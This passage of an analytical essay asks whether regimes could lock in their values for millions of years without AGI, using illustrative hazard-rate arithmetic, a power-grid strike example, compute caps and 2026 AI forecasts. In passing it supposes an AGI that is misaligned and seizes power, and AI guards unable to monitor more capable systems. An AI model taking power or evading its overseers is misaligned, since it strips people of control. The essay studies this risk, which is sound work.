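- F is the number of lines that fail each week, here 100
- C is the number that all the crews together can mend each week, here 125
- w is the share of the crews that keeps working

If the crews can mend at least as many lines as fail each week (Cw ≥ F), the grid doesn't collapse. A strike by a fifth of the workers wouldn't bring it down, since the other 4,000 could still mend the 100 lines that fail each week. If 40% refused to work, 25 more lines would fail each week than the rest could mend, and the grid would collapse after 20 weeks. If everyone refused, it would collapse after five.

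But the regime needs to keep just part of the grid running. Suppose its computers, barracks and chip factories, and the farms that feed its loyal workers, depend on 4,000 of the lines. About 40 of these fail each week, and this part of the grid collapses when 200 are broken. The regime can send every remaining crew there and leave the rest of the country without power. It then needs only 1,600 loyal workers, so this part would collapse only if more than 68% of the crews refused to work.

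Replacements make a successful strike harder still. If AI can train enough newcomers within ten weeks to do the repairs, the strikers have to bring down the essential lines before then. They can do so only if the loyal crews mend fewer than 20 lines a week, which would require more than 84% of the workers, or over 4,200 people, to refuse to work. If the training took only four weeks, even a complete strike would fail, because the essential lines would keep working for five.

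Sabotage could help the crews regain leverage. If strikers doubled the number of faults on the essential lines to 80 a week, the regime would need 3,200 loyal workers to keep up. With no replacements available, a refusal by just over 36% of the crews would eventually be enough.

The numbers are invented, and a real grid might collapse much faster if a few critical lines failed together. But the example shows why the crews' power depends heavily on how quickly the regime can replace them. In the example, robots could also end this power without doing all the repairs. If they could mend 40 lines a week, less than half of what the whole grid needs, the regime could keep its essential lines working without any loyal electricians.

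### A temporary or a lasting lack of robots

A regime that expects to have capable robots in twenty years needs its workers to obey for only twenty years, which many governments have managed without AI. AI could shorten the wait by designing better robots and training the software that controls them, while people built the first factories under its direction. In Karnofsky's account, AI systems also rely on human helpers only at first, using them to obtain property and money, and later build their own robots and weapons.

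If AI did solve the technical problems, cost probably wouldn't hold robots back for long. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. It would pay for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A robot as slow as those in the Chinese workshop, which take about two and a half times as long as a person, would need about 15 weeks. Both figures leave out the cost of electricity, repairs and the people who step in when the robot fails.

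Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics company Pantograph, predicts that in less than two years a robot will be able to assemble copies of itself. He has a commercial interest in the prediction, and assembling a robot from finished parts is much easier than mining the metal and making the chips. An institution could do without human manual labor only once its machines could also make and repair everything they depend on. That might take much longer, but it would be surprising if it were still impossible after millions of years of research.

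The lack of robots might last if robotics research stopped. Countries could ban robots that repair essential equipment, or a regime could halt technological progress to protect its values from new situations. A regime that halted progress before it had such robots would still need human crews, and would have given up its best chance of replacing them. Such a regime would therefore have a strong reason to develop robots first, even if it planned to stop all other change afterwards.

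The crews would have reason to stop the robots from being built, because a strike would no longer threaten the regime once robots could repair the essential lines. They would be best able to do this while the factories still needed people, but at that point many of them might welcome the machines as a relief from dangerous work.

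## How long lock-in without AGI could last

A regime that depends on human repair crews might survive a strike, a disputed succession or a lost war, but to keep its values fixed for millions of years, it would have to survive every such crisis. Over that much time, even a small yearly risk of collapse makes collapse almost certain.

### How yearly risks add up

The hazard rate is the chance per year that an order which has lasted so far comes to an end. If this rate never changes, the probability of lasting T years is

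S(T) = exp(−hT)

where h is the hazard rate and exp(−hT) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power −hT. Since exp(−0.693) is one half, the order has an even chance of lasting 0.693/h years.

| Hazard rate per year | Even chance of lasting | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 1 in 22,000 | practically none |
| 0.1% | 690 years | 37% | practically none |
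| 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% | practically none |
| 0.0001% | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 37% |

To have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, an order needs a risk of ending of about one in 1.4 million each year. If that risk starts at 1% a year, it would have to fall by a factor of more than 14,000.

No state has come close to lasting that long. The Aztec empire, an example from Finnveden and colleagues, lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their local allies invaded. The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, which an institution with a hazard rate of 1% a year has an even chance of reaching. Some institutions have lasted much longer. Pharaohs ruled Egypt, with interruptions, for about 3,000 years, and the Catholic Church is nearly 2,000 years old. At a hazard rate of 1%, an institution would have only about one chance in 500 million of lasting 2,000 years, so the Church has probably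 faced a much lower risk. But even at 1 in 2,000 a year, which would make the Church's age unsurprising, it would have practically no chance of lasting a million years. These are also exceptions, since thousands of other dynasties and cults have disappeared.

An institution's age is also a poor guide to how long its values have lasted. The economist Robin Hanson observes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that firms, clubs, cities and nations seem roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. For example, nineteenth-century popes condemned freedom of religion, but the Church endorsed it in 1965. The hazard rate for value lock-in has to include changes like this, even when the institution survives.

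Nobody knows the hazard rate of a regime that has never existed, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than a single best guess would suggest. Suppose there is a 99% chance that a regime's annual hazard rate is 1%, and a 1% chance that it is only one in 10 million. Its chance of lasting a million years is then about 0.9%, almost all of which comes from the second possibility. The chance of very long lock-in therefore depends mostly on whether any regime without AGI could reach an extremely low hazard rate, and much less on how long a typical one would last.

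### Becoming safer over time

A regime could use each period of security to prepare for a longer one, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, so it doesn't have to be extremely safe from the start.

Building lock-in gradually would make it easier to begin. The regime could spread the work over centuries and wait for technology it didn't yet have. Its founders also wouldn't need to agree at the start on exactly which values to fix. They could first make society stable in other ways, then narrow the range of permitted values as they became more confident. Finnveden and colleagues add that some early work, such as setting up central enforcement of international agreements, takes roughly the same effort however much stability is sought, so further stability might take little extra effort once that work was done. They are describing a society with AGI, but a regime without it could also learn from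 experience and spread out the work.

#### An illustration with a falling hazard rate

Suppose a regime's hazard rate is 1% a year throughout its first century, 0.5% throughout its second, 0.25% throughout its third, and so on. To find its chance of survival, one adds up the yearly rates. They come to 1 for the first century, 0.5 for the second and 0.25 for the third, and the total never exceeds 2 however many centuries pass. The regime's chance of surviving indefinitely is therefore exp(−2), or about 0.14. If it started at 0.1% a year, the total would never exceed 0.2, and the chance would be exp(−0.2), or about 0.82. (If the rate fell smoothly instead of once a century, the chances would be 0.24 and 0.87.)

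Half of the total risk comes in the first century. A regime that starts with a 1% annual risk of ending has a 37% chance of surviving that century and, if it does, the same chance of lasting forever.

The result depends heavily on how fast the hazard rate falls. If the rate halved every 500 years instead of every 100, a regime that started at 1% a year would have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving indefinitely. Indefinite survival also requires the halving to continue. If the rate halved every century but stopped falling after five centuries, it would stay at about 0.03% a year, and half of the regimes that had survived until then would fall within another 2,200 years.

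A regime's hazard rate can keep falling forever without making permanent survival possible. For example, if the rate is always one divided by the regime's age in years, it is 1% at age 100 and 0.1% at age 1,000. At any age, the regime then has an even chance of surviving to twice that age. Starting from age 100, it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching a million years, and it is certain to collapse eventually.

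### What could keep the risk falling without AGI

A regime's hazard rate is roughly the sum of the rates from each separate danger, so eliminating some dangers may not help much. Karnofsky lists several reasons why past rulers couldn't keep things as they were: rulers died, new generations replaced old ones, governments couldn't monitor or control everything, natural events such as changes in climate disrupted society, many governments wanted to improve things, and other societies could attack. If these six contributed equally to a hazard rate of 1% a year, a regime that eliminated five of them would still have only an even chance of lasting about 400 years.

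Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly reduce all of these dangers except attack by other societies. One of his examples is "digital people", software versions of humans who needn't age and who live in a virtual environment. A ruler could program the environment to reset whenever anything important changed. A regime without AGI or digital people would need a different remedy for each danger. It might extend its leaders' lives, use narrow AI to watch the population, and store food for bad harvests. None of these measures would stop leaders from changing their minds or deciding that reform would make people better off.

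#### Learning about rare failures

The early improvements might be fairly easy. A regime that suffers a revolt every twenty years can study what went wrong and try something else. But its hazard rate has to halve 14 times to go from 1% to below 0.00007%. For the later halvings, the regime would have to prevent failures it has never seen, such as a type of collapse that might happen once in 100,000 years, and it would have no quick way to find out whether its precautions worked.

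Under a common statistical rule, n years without a failure give 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 3/n. To confirm a yearly risk of 0.0000007 this way, a regime would need more than four million years without a failure. Dividing the world into 1,000 provinces and observing them all at once would reduce the time to about 4,300 years, but it would give no information about dangers that strike every province together.

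An institution with AGI can test copies of its AI staff in thousands of simulated crises. A regime without AGI can test its narrow programs too, but it can't copy its generals, engineers and voters to see how they would behave in a war that hasn't happened. It would have to rely on theory and large safety margins.

#### Stopping change, and decay

A regime could instead remove the dangers of new technology by halting all progress. But it would then also stop finding new ways to protect itself, so it would need to become very safe before it froze society. If its risk of collapse were still 0.1% per year at that point, it would have an even chance of lasting about 700 years.

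The hazard rate could also rise. Hanson notes that software never has to die, yet it consistently "rots", gradually ceasing to work properly. A regime run by hundreds of connected programs might accumulate faults that nobody fully understood, especially after the engineers who wrote the programs had died. If its hazard rate started at 0.1% a year and doubled every century, the regime would have an even chance of ending within about 300 years. Freezing society would reduce this problem, since programs often fail because the machines and other programs around them change. But some hardware would still wear out, and people would have to know how to make identical replacements.

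Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to speed up the technological and social processes behind wars and shifts of power, so that people might see a lot of turmoil in a single year. A society without AGI would change more slowly, so its yearly risk of upheaval could be lower at first. But its rulers would have less reason to invest in stability. With AGI, rulers might need to make society much more stable just to stay in power for the rest of their lives, and Finnveden and colleagues think this could lead them to make many of the early investments that lock-in requires.

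### If somebody later invents AGI

A society without AGI may later develop it. A regime that hoped to last for millions of years would have to either prevent people from ever building AGI or make sure that it controlled AGI when it arrived. Otherwise, it would risk losing power to whoever controlled it.

#### Preventing AGI

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI nanny" that would watch over the world and hold back more powerful AI until people understood how to build it safely. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, so a regime that relied on it would already have AGI. Alexey Turchin, who writes about threats to human survival, later suggested that narrow AI might be enough. A leading state could use it to gain a decisive advantage over its rivals, then run worldwide surveillance to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Both men wanted to delay dangerous AI,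 but a regime could use the same methods to protect its values.

Narrow AI could help a regime detect AGI projects by tracking sales of advanced chips, looking for unusual electricity use, and reading researchers' messages. This would work best while building AGI required a large data centre, which is hard to hide. If the price of computing power kept falling tenfold every decade, a project that needed 10,000 chips today would need only one chip 40 years from now. The regime would therefore have to stop progress in chips too, and probably in large parts of computer science and brain research.

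The inspectors would also need to recognise a route to AGI that nobody had thought of before. Finnveden and colleagues raise a similar problem for an institution that already has AGI: its AI guards might not understand what a much more capable system was doing, so it might have to ban all AI better than its own. But those guards would be at least as capable as people, whereas narrow programs would have to pass anything unfamiliar to human inspectors, who could fail to recognise the threat, take bribes or secretly support the AGI project.

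The greatest temptation to break the ban might be inside the regime. The officials who enforced it would have the best computers and know the most about forbidden research, and a faction losing a struggle for the leadership could gain a great deal by building AGI first. Even if the regime destroyed all its records of AI research, people might rediscover it. People went from the first farms to the first computers in only about 10,000 years, and a million years is a hundred times as long. The regime would have to keep the yearly risk of failure below about one in 1.4 million to have an even chance of enforcing the ban for a million years, even if it faced no other dangers.

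A temporary ban could also lead to lock-in by accident. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a "long reflection", in which people would make the world safe and then debate values for centuries before doing anything irreversible. He accepts that this would mean locking in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to protect such a period could itself end up fixing everyone's values. A worldwide system for preventing AGI raises the same concern, because people might be unable to remove it once the emergency was over. By the arithmetic above, though, it would still be unlikely to last for millions of years without AGI.

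#### Failing to prevent or control it

New technologies have changed societies' values before. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of farming, which led people to live close together in larger groups. This favoured more hierarchical government and probably made people more willing to accept inequality. The printing press later helped Protestantism spread.

New technology might eventually stop destabilizing societies for two reasons. Society might invent every major technology, or one coalition, with as many loyal AI systems as it wanted, might become so dominant that no invention could let a weaker group overpower it. A regime without AGI can't rely on either reason, because it doesn't have unlimited loyal AI systems and at least one major technology, AGI, is still to come. If a rival built AGI first, that rival might be able to produce more scientists, soldiers and weapons than the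 regime could, however much the regime had spent on surveillance.

#### Controlling AGI when it arrives

The regime's task would be much easier if it only had to last until it built AGI. With a hazard rate of 1% a year, it would have a 74% chance of lasting 30 years. Suppose it then had an 80% chance of controlling the first AGI and a 70% chance of aligning it. The chance of all three would be about 41%, compared with practically no chance of lasting a million years at the same hazard rate. These invented figures illustrate how much less a regime needs from narrow AI if AGI is coming soon.

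Narrow AI could affect whose values AGI later preserves. For example, a government might use face recognition and automated censorship to defeat its opponents, and still be in power when its engineers built AGI. It could train the AGI on its doctrine and gradually replace its human officials with it. If the opposition had won, the AGI might have preserved a constitution with free elections instead.

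Under Finnveden and colleagues' definition, such a lock-in could begin before AGI exists. Their imaginary observer, who has watched millions of similar civilisations, might be able to predict years in advance that the regime would build AGI and use it to make its doctrine permanent. At the time of that prediction, most other values would already have little chance of ever prevailing. AGI would still be necessary for the lock-in to last, but people who waited for AGI before trying to prevent the lock-in could be too late.

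This route can still fail at the handover. The engineers who train the first AGI might secretly give it their own values, or the AGI might be misaligned and take power for itself. The regime's leaders might also disagree about what their doctrine means when they have to specify it precisely enough for a machine to follow.

AGI could help with such disagreements. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups with different values could jointly design AI systems to pursue a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Two repressive blocs that didn't trust each other could protect both their doctrines this way. Without AGI, each bloc would have to trust people to carry out the agreement, and later leaders might break it.

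### Doubts that any lock-in would last

Some critics doubt that values would stay fixed for millions of years even with AGI. Many of their objections apply more strongly to a regime without AGI.

#### Values that drift

In 2018 Hanson compared historical changes in values to a random walk, in which each step goes in an unpredictable direction, and saw no obvious limit to how far values could drift. He also thought that new generations with new values might be as much of a problem as AI systems with new values.

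In the simplest random walk, the typical distance from the starting point grows with the square root of the number of steps. A million years is about 33,000 human generations, so values that moved one step per generation would typically end up about 180 steps from where they began. This distance is proportional to the size of each step, so a regime that tolerated a drift of ten steps of the original size would have to make each step about 18 times smaller.

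A regime would do much better to correct the drift as it happened. If each generation undid just a tenth of the accumulated distance, values would typically stay within two or three steps of the start, however many generations passed. But somebody has to measure that distance, and without AGI, the people who do so have grown up with values that have already moved. Even with an exact copy of the founding texts, they might sincerely correct their society towards what they wrongly thought the founders meant.

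Human nature may itself limit how far values drift, since people in very different societies love their children and resent being cheated. This could help a regime whose doctrine suited human nature. But a doctrine that demanded constant sacrifice would face pressure in the same direction in every generation, which would be a bigger problem for it than random drift.

#### Immortality without stability

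In his book, MacAskill argues that AGI could lock in values partly because software can be copied accurately and never has to die. Hanson objects that immortality doesn't guarantee either stable values or control of the world. He gives the example of bacteria, which were until recently thought to be individually immortal and have always competed with each other. Hanson thinks only one scenario MacAskill mentions might lead to permanent control, in which a single AI system very quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts that this will happen.

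Hanson also accuses MacAskill of confusing two ways values might stop changing. One power might take over and impose its values on everyone, or competition in a stable universe might eventually make the "fittest" values the most common. Hanson expects competition to take much longer than central regulators would to make values converge.

Finnveden and colleagues expect resets, tests and supervision, as well as immortality, to keep values stable. They also assume that most of the world's powers agree to set up the institution, so no single AI system has to seize control. This is a good reply for an institution with AGI. Without AGI, the world's powers could still agree to set up a common government, but they would have to staff it with people, who can't be reset. Hanson's comparison with firms and nations would then apply directly, because the government would be the same kind of organisation.

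#### Whether lock-in is a trap

Karnofsky calls lock-in a weak point in his argument that this could be the most important century in history, and says he hasn't examined it thoroughly. One general reason he gives to expect lock-in anyway is that a society that stays open to change keeps having opportunities to choose lock-in, while a society that chooses it for even a few years might never be able to go back. Finnveden and colleagues argue similarly that if society has some fixed chance every year of entering a stable state, it will probably enter one eventually.

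This argument is much weaker if societies can leave that state. Suppose an open society has a 0.1% chance each year of falling under a regime that tries to lock in its values, and such a regime has a 1% chance each year of collapsing. In the long run, the world would spend only about 9% of its time under such regimes. If the regimes never collapsed, this would rise to 100%. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that lock-in can last, which is doubtful without AGI.

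Temporary regimes could still be dangerous, because one of them might be in power when AGI arrived. In this example, the chance would be about 9% if AGI arrived at a random time in the distant future. It would be higher if the technologies that came shortly before AGI also made repression easier. People could reduce this chance by making such regimes less likely to arise. Karnofsky describes a possible future in which societies deliberately protect diversity, freedom and even some randomness, so that nobody can lock in their values and competition doesn't determine the outcome.

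#### What lock-in would cost

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised another doubt in October 2022, in an online discussion of the paper by Finnveden and colleagues. He imagined a civilisation that had locked in the goal of maximising pleasure. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new design would produce pleasure twice as efficiently. The argument exploits a flaw in reasoning that is widespread among the civilisation's AI systems, and the design actually produces something else. The civilisation adopts it and abandons its original goal without noticing.

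Finnveden agreed that a civilisation which kept thinking about its values would face this risk, but thought it could reduce the risk by repeating its reasoning under many conditions and having many people and AI systems review it. His best guess was that a competent civilisation which cared about getting the right answer would probably succeed. A more extreme civilisation could give most of its AI systems narrow jobs, let a few work on engineering, and forbid all of them from doing anything like philosophy, though he said this seemed like a bad idea.

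A regime that had only narrow AI would already be close to this extreme arrangement. Its face-recognition programs couldn't be misled by an argument about pleasure, because they wouldn't understand it. But its human leaders could be, and the regime would need them to think about strategy, technology and the meaning of its doctrine, so it would still be vulnerable to such arguments.

Riedel also responded to Dai's example by saying that the paper was mostly about whether lock-in was feasible, not whether it was desirable or likely. Dai questioned whether it was useful to ask only about feasibility. He argued that if the only way to achieve lock-in destroyed 99% of the future's potential value, that would be more important to know. He admitted that this criticism might be unfair, since he already thought lock-in was feasible for anyone willing to accept extreme losses and was more interested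 in whether it could be done with acceptable ones.

Other parts of the discussion suggest that a civilisation with AGI could stay stable without giving up much. A commenter, Trammell, asked whether a civilisation would fall behind its rivals if it devoted 96% of its storage to backup copies. Finnveden answered that it would sacrifice little if it protected only a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. He added that preventing errors might help it compete, since errors could split a civilisation into quarrelling factions that a united enemy could easily conquer. The paper also argues that AGI could make society so rich that people could devote resources to stability and still live extremely well.

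A regime without AGI would have a much smaller economy from which to pay for the guards, inspectors and repair crews it needed in every generation. If it banned AGI, it would also give up the medicines and wealth that AGI might have provided. These burdens could make the regime less stable. If Caplan is right about why totalitarian rule ended in the Soviet Union and China, a regime that lasted a million years would have to find leaders willing to accept these burdens in every generation, unless it could stop its leaders from ageing.

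## What the study of a single AGI leaves out

Lock-in without AGI would be unlikely to last for millions of years, but weaker AI could still affect who controls AGI when it arrives, and people could lose the chance to prevent a lock-in years before anyone completed one. The argument of Finnveden and colleagues therefore does not cover the whole risk.

To test how much a study of AGI alone misses, forecasters could estimate how likely long-lasting lock-in would be if nobody ever built AGI, and how much less likely lock-in through AGI would be if nobody had first used weaker AI to gain or keep power. If both estimates were close to zero, studying AGI alone would be enough.

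### Adding up the routes

Suppose lock-in could happen by three routes, with invented probabilities. An institution uses AGI to fix its values (5%), a government does so with narrow AI (3%), or values become fixed without a plan, through competition or through feedback between people and language models (2%). If the routes are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or about 90.3%, so the total risk is about 9.7%. Someone who studied only AGI would miss almost half of that risk.

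But the routes may not be independent. With the same three probabilities, the total could be as high as 10% if no two routes could occur together, or as low as 5% if the other two occurred only in futures where an institution also used AGI to fix its values.

A large overlap is quite plausible. A government that used narrow AI to stay in power might be able to keep its values fixed for millions of years only by building AGI later. A forecast of how likely any institution is to use AGI in this way would already include that government. Suppose AGI completes the lock-in in five-sixths of the narrow-AI cases and three-quarters of the unplanned ones. Each route then adds only 0.5% outside the AGI figure, and the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.995 × 0.995, or about 5.9%. The estimate based on AGI alone would be too low by less than one percentage point, instead of almost five.

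This assumes that the forecaster had all those governments in mind. A forecaster who pictured only a technology company whose AGI suddenly overtook everyone else's might have left out a police state that built AGI ten years later. Two people can therefore agree that the risk from AGI is 5% and mean different things. Before comparing their estimates, they would have to list the kinds of future each includes.

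### When the choices close

An estimate can have the right total and still mislead people about how long they have to act. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that people should not focus only on aligning superintelligence and leave it to solve their other problems, because some of those problems will arrive first and some solutions will work only if people start early. For example, rivals who don't know which of them will build AGI might agree in advance to share power, but the winner would have little reason to agree once it had built AGI.

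Weaker AI could close such opportunities even sooner. Suppose a parliament can still pass a law that stops any one person from controlling the automated police, but each year there is a 10% chance that the ruling party becomes strong enough to block it. If AGI is eight years away, the parliament has a 43% chance of still being able to pass the law when AGI arrives, so reformers who waited until then would probably be too late.

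### Who can make a difference

Someone who expects lock-in to come from a single AGI will mostly watch the few companies that might build one, and the governments that regulate them. The other routes involve many more people, including police departments that choose whether to buy face recognition, ministries that decide which clerks to replace with AI, and companies that decide how much of their users' writing to train on.

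These people can affect the risk even if every lock-in needs AGI to complete it. Suppose a repressive government has a 20% chance of leading the world when AGI arrives. Suppose also that such a government would have a 20% chance of using AGI to lock in its values, and any other leader would have a 1.25% chance. The total risk is then 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0125, or 5%. If surveillance technology raises the chance that a repressive government leads from 20% to 30%, the total rises to about 6.9%. A ban on exporting surveillance systems might then prevent more than a quarter of the lock-ins, even though all of them use AGI.

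The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that people who promote AI and people who warn that it could end humanity both help to sustain a vision of AI with supreme capabilities. That vision could distract people from what governments and companies are doing with ordinary systems. But this doesn't show that the vision is false, and progress in 2026 has made it harder to dismiss.

### Rules for one model at a time

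A law that applies only to the most capable models has the same gap. Under the European Union's 2024 AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or basic arithmetic steps. They can also designate smaller models, such as those with many users. The company must then test the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

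The threshold applies to each model separately. If twenty companies each trained a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations, all twenty models would fall below it, although together they would have used 18 times the threshold amount. Companies above the threshold must assess the risks of their own models, but none has a clear duty to assess the models' combined effects. Hewitt and colleagues found that six different models influenced people's opinions in very similar ways. Each company could truthfully report that its own model had a small effect, while the public heard much the same arguments from all of them.

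Other parts of the Act don't depend on a model's size. They ban some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and tightly restrict live face recognition by police in public places. These rules are much more relevant to lock-in with narrow AI than any limit on training. But the Act exempts military AI, so it would not stop a government from replacing its soldiers with autonomous weapons.

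Regulators who wanted to detect lock-in across many systems would need to measure things no single company can see. They might track how many ministries rely on the same model, how quickly each ministry could replace it, and whether any one person can give orders to all of a country's automated police. The government itself would also need limits, since it might try to lock in its own values.

### Banning AGI and keeping the tools

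In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) proposes that governments prevent anyone from building AGI while companies continue to make less dangerous AI. He defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He argues that most of the benefits could come from "Tool AI", which lacks at least one of these properties or stays under reliable human control. His main concern is that people will lose control to AI, but his proposal would also affect each route to lock-in.

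Aguirre wants a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any AI output, and a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on how fast a system runs. The United States and China would have to agree to this, and an international agency would check compliance. Companies that built systems with all three dangerous properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. They could avoid this strict liability by showing that a system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably safe.

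He thinks governments could enforce the caps because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips. Chips could contain hardware that reveals their location, limits which other chips they can connect to, and stops them from working unless a "governor" keeps renewing permission.

#### Counting computation across systems

Aguirre's caps are harder to evade than a threshold for single models. For each output, he would count every earlier computation that could have changed it, including the training of any other model that contributed. If one agent gathered data, a second analysed it and a third wrote the report, the total would include the computation used by all three. Splitting an AGI into narrow parts would therefore not be enough to escape the caps.

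The count stops wherever a person has significantly changed the material. This sensibly avoids counting the whole history of computing, but it leaves out systems that affect each other through people. If officials revised each program's output before passing it to the next, regulators would count the programs separately. In the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe, the count could stop at whatever people write between one model and the next, so the loop might never approach the cap.

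#### Which routes would stay open

| Route to lock-in | Likely effect of the proposal |
|---|---|
| An institution with AGI | Closed while the caps are low enough and the major powers obey them |
| A government with narrow AI | Mostly open |
| Many narrow systems working together | Partly closed, unless people revise the outputs between systems |
| Gradual loss of human influence | Slower, because the economy would still need many workers |
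| Feedback between people and language models | Mostly open |

Lock-in through narrow AI would still be possible under Aguirre's proposal because it would regulate narrow systems mainly according to their risks and uses. Face recognition is highly capable at its task but neither general nor autonomous, so companies could train it without a licence. National authorities would decide whether anyone needed approval to use it. An armed drone that was both autonomous and highly capable would face stricter rules, but national authorities would again be in charge, so a repressive government would in effect be approving its own tools.

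Aguirre acknowledges that governments might use AI to keep power, and that power could still become concentrated after a ban on AGI. To spread power more widely, he suggests publicly owned AI, payments to people whose data trains the models, and AI assistants with a legal duty to serve their users. A democracy might adopt such measures, but a dictator would have little reason to.

The proposal would do more to prevent a gradual loss of influence. Aguirre hopes a ban on AGI would keep the economy in the early stage of automation, before wages collapse, when employers and governments still need people. But he expects many workers to lose their jobs anyway, and calls personalised persuasion a significant threat even without AGI.

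Suppose the ban reduced the risk of lock-in through AGI from 5% to 0.5%, using the invented probabilities from earlier. If the other two routes didn't depend on AGI and stayed at 3% and 2%, the total risk would fall only from 9.7% to about 5.4%. If they usually needed AGI to produce lock-in, and contributed 0.5% each without it, the total would fall from 5.9% to about 1.5%. A ban would therefore remove a larger share of the total risk if the other routes depended more on AGI.

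#### Whether the ban would last

The caps would become less effective as engineers learned to train equally capable models with less computation. Karnofsky roughly estimated that training the first AI able to do any remote job would take 10³⁰ operations, a thousand times Aguirre's limit. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, engineers would close a thousandfold gap in seven or eight years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports a threefold yearly fall for language models, a rate that would close the gap in a little over six years.

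Aguirre anticipates this problem and would let the international agency lower the caps. He sees the ban as a way to gain time, after which humanity might decide to build AGI that it could control. But the major powers would have to keep agreeing to lower the caps, and under any regime that lasted for millions of years, somebody might still eventually invent AGI.

The controls on chips could also help someone lock in their values. A governor that can stop dangerous training could also switch off an opposition party's computers. Aguirre suggests that chips could require permission from several governors, so no single one could authorise their use. But if withholding permission could switch a chip off, a few hostile governors might be able to shut it down together. Designers would have to decide how many governors must agree to permit a computation, and how many to stop one.

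### How soon AGI may arrive

AGI may come so soon that lock-in without it has little time to happen. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone starts a lasting lock-in without AGI. The chance of this happening before AGI would be about 0.2% if AGI were two years away, and 2.4% if it were 24 years away. Researchers who expect AGI within two years could reasonably spend most of their time on AGI.

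#### Evidence of faster progress

Researchers at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports their estimate that since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined measure of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The researchers attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress.

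The estimate is uncertain, however. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't fully check the work because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up too. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models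 on its own.

#### Forecasts that disagree

Five days after METR published its report, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its predicted dates much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, roughly an AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows development.

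In August, members of the same group had shortened their predictions only slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The METR report was the largest reason for the change. Even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance of such a large acceleration by November had been less than 4%. The new forecasts may therefore be a sensible response to surprising evidence, but they rely heavily on an estimate that outsiders can't check. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that predictions should become shorter but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

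In June, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, reported a much later date for AGI. Its panel's median forecast was 2050, according to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"). The panel used a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform experts in the top 10% on 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The survey ended in May, so the panel couldn't take METR's findings into account.

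Forecasters like these have recently been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters, who have excellent records on world events, underestimated AI progress the most. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. This is a good reason to doubt the 2050 estimate, although forecasters who underestimated progress in mathematics could still be right about the harder parts of running a company or a ministry.

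Other experts' estimates fall between these dates. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said in December 2025 that AGI could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he expected it in two or three. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in April he still listed continuous learning, memory and consistent reasoning among the problems to solve. An AI judge meant to apply fixed values to unfamiliar cases would need at least memory and consistent reasoning.

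In an October survey of 103 researchers, 22% thought AGI already existed, while 52% thought reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough (described in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, "Researchers warn about the greatest risk of AI", 2026). The survey was small, but it shows people may never agree on when the period before AGI ended.

#### What a short wait would change

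If AGI arrives in 2027, an estimate of the total risk that leaves out lock-in without AGI will be only slightly too low. But it would matter more who holds power before then, because there would be little time to replace them. The governments and companies that control AGI would probably be those already powerful, and they would already have surveillance systems, automated weapons and chatbots with millions of users.

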